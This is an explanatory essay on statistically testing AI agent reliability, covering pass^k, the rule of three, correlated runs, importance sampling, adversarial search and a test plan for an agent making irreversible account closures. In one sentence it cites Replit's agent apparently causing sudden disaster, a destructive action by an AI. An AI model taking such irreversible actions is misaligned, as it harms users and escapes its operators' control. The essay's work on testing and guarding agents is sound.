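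Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a function, test them all and keep one that works. It is the wrong measure for refunds, because an agent can't issue ten refunds and keep the best.

To estimate pass^k from *n* runs with *c* successes, a tester takes every possible group of *k* runs and counts the share in which all succeeded:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With five successes in ten runs, 10 of the 120 groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 8.3%. Another 10 groups contain only failures, so pass@3 is 91.7%. Cubing the observed success rate of 50% gives 12.5% for pass^3. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

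In the largest recent set of results, *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A run passed only if it left the company's records in the right state, with no unwanted changes. *GRADUS* (2026) gives figures for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) had models play against a strong engine from 119 Chinese chess positions with a forced checkmate.

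| Model and test | One run | Runs in a row (*k*) | All *k* succeed | All *k*, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, business tasks | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3, business tasks | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | Below 0.01% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks | 51.7% | 20 | 10.9% | Below 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, τ²-bench | 90% | 3 | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, τ²-bench | 86% | 3 | 76% | 64% |
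| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chinese chess | 22.1% | 3 | 5.9% | 1.1% |

The last column shows the average success rate raised to the power of *k*. The measured figures are all higher, so each model has some tasks that it nearly always completes and others that it usually fails. This helps a company that can tell the two groups apart. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 grows from nine points on a single run to 30 points over 20 runs, so the two differ much more in consistency than their averages suggest.

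The figures for 20 runs are somewhat too high because Li and colleagues used the shortcut, which scores a task with 19 successes in 20 runs as 0.36 instead of 0. On the other hand, a language model played the customer and worded its replies differently each time, so the agents had to handle variation in the customer's replies as well as their own randomness.

Pass@k and pass^k can be far apart. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the business tasks at least once in 20 runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved eight of the 21 biology tasks in *scBench-Long* (2026) at least once, but only one every time.

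### How much a clean record proves

Twenty successes in a row sounds convincing, but an agent that fails 10% of the time achieves it in 12% of attempts. In general, an agent with failure probability *q* gets through *n* independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, a tester who sees a clean record can reject *q* at 95% confidence. The largest failure rate that the tester can't reject solves

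(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Independent runs, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 runs. A hundred such runs support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3%.

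Even an agent that meets the claim can easily fail this test. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs has half the failure rate the claim allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. For an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs, the chance is 74%. If the tester instead plans 4,742 runs and allows one failure, passing supports the same claim, and the second agent's chance of passing rises to 92%.

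The tester has to choose the number of runs and the number of permitted failures before testing starts. Adding runs after a failure until the record looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high. So does repairing the agent and keeping its earlier clean runs, since those runs tested a different agent. According to Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, evidence is also no longer valid once the model, its tools or the documents it consults change.

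### Repeated runs and independent runs

The formula assumes that runs are independent and drawn from the work the agent will do. Rotated copies of a board, as in ELF OpenGo's ladder test, don't meet this condition. Repeat runs of one task with a new *seed*, the number that starts a program's random choices, don't meet it either.

Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks 30 times each and sees no failures. If failure is pure chance and equally likely on every task, the 3,000 clean runs support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the task alone determines whether the agent fails, repeating a task adds no information, and the bound is 3%. Most agents are somewhere in between, and the tester can't tell where from runs with no failures.

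Milletarì and Kundu derive the corresponding formula for an average success rate. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance of the average is

(variance between tasks + average variance between runs / *N*) / *M*

More runs per task reduce only the second term. In the simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives 2.5 points, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is. Even with unlimited runs per task, the expected error for 20 tasks of this kind stays at about 6.5 points.

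Repeated runs of one task are the right evidence when the agent's job is to repeat that task. If an agent will run the same backup every night, a tester learns more from 3,000 runs of that backup than from 3,000 different tasks.

Failures can also cluster in time. Pan and colleagues reanalysed how often self-driving test cars left autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall over this period, by 1.9 standard errors. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. After accounting for this extra variation, the decline was only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

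### When testing alone is not enough

For some systems, one failure in 1,000 runs is far too many. US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

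Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. They added that redundancy doesn't avoid the problem. Engineers can run several separately written programs and take a vote, but the very low failure rate they calculate holds only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by considering how well past success predicts future success. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *n* runs without a failure, the chance that the next *n* will also be free of failures is about one half. After 3,000 clean runs, for example, the chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 is still about one half.

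Software agent runs are much cheaper than flight hours. Those in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cost about half a cent each, so 3 million would cost about $15,000. That many runs without a failure would be enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million, provided someone could supply 3 million different realistic tasks and grade them correctly. Few benchmarks come close to meeting those conditions. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A grader that misses half the failures doubles the true bound, and one that wrongly fails one sound run in 500 makes a clean record of 2,995 runs almost impossible.

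Engineers know more about a system than its test results. They can inspect a small program completely or prove it correct. Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 how to combine such evidence with tests. Suppose a complex system fails on at most one in 1,000 demands, and a simple guard blocks its bad actions. If there is at most a 1% chance that the guard contains any fault, the chance that both fail on a random demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs is unsafe because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. This calculation avoids that problem because it uses the chance that the guard has a fault, and a guard without faults never fails.

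This helps wherever an exact checker exists, as in Lean proofs, but the original argument still applies to a learned evaluator used without one. Nobody can inspect a large network's weights and conclude that it is probably free of faults, and KataGo's record in millions of ordinary games did not reveal its weakness against rings of stones.

### Testing the steps that decide the result

Most steps in an agent's run aren't critical, so most of a random run reveals little about fatal errors. A tester can instead start the agent just before a critical step. In a game, an engine or endgame table can pick out positions with only one good move. To roughly estimate the failure rate for a whole task, the tester can multiply how often a run reaches each kind of critical step by how often the agent gets that kind wrong, then add the results.

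In 106 of the 119 positions in Chai and colleagues' Chinese chess test, Black threatens a forced checkmate too, so one slow move by the agent can lose the game. With full information about the board, 12 models chose the engine's preferred first move in 26.1% of games, but they won only 13.9% of the games that began with it. Scoring only first moves would have made the best models' success rates look two to five times as high as they were.

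The chosen steps may not resemble those the agent will meet. These positions come from classical collections of composed problems, so they give no direct estimate of how often a model would spoil a win in an ordinary game.

*Paired positions* expose an evaluator that recognises a pattern but ignores the decisive detail. The tester writes two versions of a position that differ only in that detail, and gives credit only if the evaluator handles both correctly. The Leela Zero networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks started the ladder on both test boards, which was correct on only one, so they would score 50% if the positions were marked separately and zero if they were marked as a pair. For an agent, the pair might be two workspaces that are identical except that one has a current backup and the other has a backup from last month.

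A pair tests only the detail that the tester thought to change.

With *graded lengths*, the tester runs the same kind of task at several lengths and extends the trend to lengths that are impractical to test. Chai and colleagues' 12 models won 11.1% of games when the mate took three moves by the agent, 6.1% when it took four, 2.9% with five and 1.8% with six. These figures fit a success rate of about 50% per move. If that rate held, the models would win one game in 1,000 when the mate took ten moves. The fit may be partly luck, since the figures average models of very different strength.

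*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides computer tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. After six segments, 47% of Claude's runs and 16% of GLM's had passed every segment. The averages are geometric means, so they reproduce the six-segment results by definition and don't show that the pass rate is constant from segment to segment.

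Extending the trend to longer tasks assumes that each step stays equally hard. That may not hold, because in Zhao's arithmetic experiments the same steps became harder when they were part of a longer task.

### Finding failures that random runs miss

In an *adversarial search*, the tester trains a program or instructs a person to make the evaluator fail. Tseng and colleagues ran one against a version of KataGo that never lost to the original ring attack. They trained the attacker further against this version, which raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92% and took 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.

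Any tester who relied on the old attacker would have concluded that KataGo was safe. A failed search for weaknesses proves little unless the searcher is at least as capable as the opponents the system will face. Even when a search finds a weakness, the result doesn't show how often that weakness matters in ordinary use.

*Importance sampling* estimates how often a rare failure occurs. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in real use and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If a condition has probability *p* in real use and *r* in the test, each failure under it counts as *p*/*r* of a failure.

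Suppose one job in 1,000 has an outdated backup, and the agent causes a permanent loss in 20% of those jobs and in no others. Its true failure rate is one in 5,000, so 3,000 ordinary runs would most likely contain no failures. If half the 3,000 test jobs have an outdated backup, the tester sees about 300 failures. To correct for the extra outdated backups, the tester weights each failure by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and gets the correct rate of 300 × 0.002 / 3,000, or 0.0002.

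Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* to measure a self-driving car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have allowed. They trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations and corrected for how rare those situations are. But the tester has to know which conditions are dangerous and how common they are. If the tester assumes that outdated backups occur in one job in 1,000 and they actually occur in one in 100, the estimate is ten times too low.

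*Splitting* divides the path to a rare failure into stages. Suppose 5% of runs make a wrong list of files, 10% of those still have the wrong list when they reach the deletion step, and 4% of those then delete without checking. The failure rate is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.04, again one in 5,000. A tester who saves the system's state at each stage can start 1,000 runs from each one and see these three events about 50, 100 and 40 times, whereas 1,000 complete runs would probably contain no failure.

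The 1,000 second-stage runs start from only about 50 different states, so they are less independent than they look. Splitting also works poorly when an agent goes from a healthy state to disaster in one step, as Replit's agent apparently did, because there is no intermediate stage to start from.

The last method is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that a model would respond harmfully to each of many requests. They recorded how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests and extended the trend. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

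This works if the requests that cause failures in use are extreme cases of the kind already in the sample. It can't predict a failure whose cause is absent from the sample. Vulnerable rings are so rare in Go that a sample of 1,000 games might easily contain none, and nothing in those games would point to them.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation from a small language model's activations. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

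### Reliability frameworks for agents

Rabanser and colleagues propose 12 measures under four headings: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, still works when conditions change, predicts when it is likely to be wrong, and limits the harm when it fails. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA, a test of general tasks such as finding information on the web. Most models handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to reworded instructions.

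Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)² for a task with success rate *p*. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. This keeps consistency separate from ability, as they intend, but it complicates their finding that small models often matched or beat large ones on consistency. They suggest that large models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more. A simpler possibility is that small models fail the same hard tasks every time.

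The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

Khanal and colleagues focus on task length. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, sorted by how long a person would need. Each model attempted each task three times with a notepad for memory and three times without, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. The notepad never helped on the longer tasks. The table shows single-run success without the notepad.

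| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues rank models by their performance on short tasks (the capability ranking) and on the longest tasks (the reliability ranking). GLM-4.5 Air falls from first on short tasks to fourth on the longest. Llama 3.3 70B is level with Qwen3 30B on short tasks and 20 points ahead on the longest. Both differences are too large to be noise. Some other changes of rank could be noise, because the top four models are within two points of each other on short tasks, with margins of error of four to five points. The reliability ranking also uses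 single-run success, not pass^k, so it shows which models can do long tasks but not how consistently they do them.

The study's figures mostly contradict its conclusion that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict. The study treats a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four short tasks in a row, so the predicted success rate is the short-task rate to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, had a predicted rate of 30% and an actual rate of 63%.

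The kind of task mattered as much as its length. On a scale that gives partial credit, programming scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight actions from an agent. Converting a decay curve over human time into an error rate per step therefore requires knowing how many steps the agents took.

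In an early trial, three models on free accounts used up their daily allowance after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%. To avoid this error, testers have to include unfinished runs when they calculate success rates.

### A test plan for three irreversible steps

Suppose an agent closes customer accounts in about 60 steps. It pays out the remaining balance, permanently erases the customer's data, and sends a confirmation letter. Nobody can reliably undo these three actions, but the agent can repeat or correct the other steps. The company wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains a wrong irreversible action.

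1. **Define failure and check the grader.** A run fails if the agent pays the wrong person or amount, erases the wrong data or erases it too early, or sends a wrong letter. A program compares the final records and the log of actions with the correct ones. A language model shouldn't do this job. All six leading models that Rahman and colleagues tested as judges were biased, either rejecting sound runs or missing real failures. The tester plants 300 different wrong actions, and if the program catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of errors of that kind.

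2. **Look for failures.** For each irreversible step, the tester writes 100 pairs of jobs that differ in one decisive detail, such as whether a payment is still pending or whether two customers share a name. These 600 runs, along with attempts to mislead the agent, serve to find faults and repair them. They don't count toward the claim.

3. **Freeze the agent and run the main test.** The tester draws 4,742 different jobs at random from the past year's closures and runs each once, in an isolated copy of the system with a simulated bank and mail service. The plan allows one failure. If the agent crashes after paying the wrong person, the run still counts as a failure.

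4. **Repeat some jobs.** Running 50 of the jobs 20 times each shows whether incomplete closures are spread evenly or concentrated in certain jobs. This gives a pass^20 for ordinary completion and doesn't affect the claim about irreversible actions.

Starting the main test just before each irreversible step saves little time, because realistic starting points have to come from the agent's own earlier work. If the three error rates add up to one in 1,000, there is only a 5% chance of seeing no error in 2,995 independent starts at each step, so 8,985 short runs without a failure would support the same claim. But getting 2,995 different starting points takes 2,995 long runs. Starting points written by hand are quicker to produce, but they leave out the mistakes the agent would have made on the way.

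If the main test produces no more than one failure, the company can claim that this version of the agent, with these tools and permissions, takes a wrong irreversible action in fewer than one in 1,000 closures like last year's. The claim assumes that the simulated bank behaves like the real one. It doesn't cover customers who try to deceive the agent, and it no longer applies once the company changes the model.

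The main test also doesn't establish reliability for every type of customer. If one account in 200 is jointly owned, the test will include about 24 joint accounts. Even if all 24 runs are clean, the failure rate for joint accounts could be as high as 12%. Lowering that upper limit below 1% takes about 300 clean runs on different joint accounts.

At 200 closures a week, a failure rate of just under one in 1,000 would still mean about ten wrong irreversible actions a year. The company would need about 31,000 clean runs to claim fewer than one a year by testing alone. It would be cheaper to write a small program that checks each payment, deletion and letter against the company's records before it goes out. If inspection leaves at most a 1% chance of any fault in that program, the expected number falls to about one in ten years under Littlewood and Rushby's argument. The 1% is a judgement, not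 a test result, and it has to include the possibility that the records are wrong.
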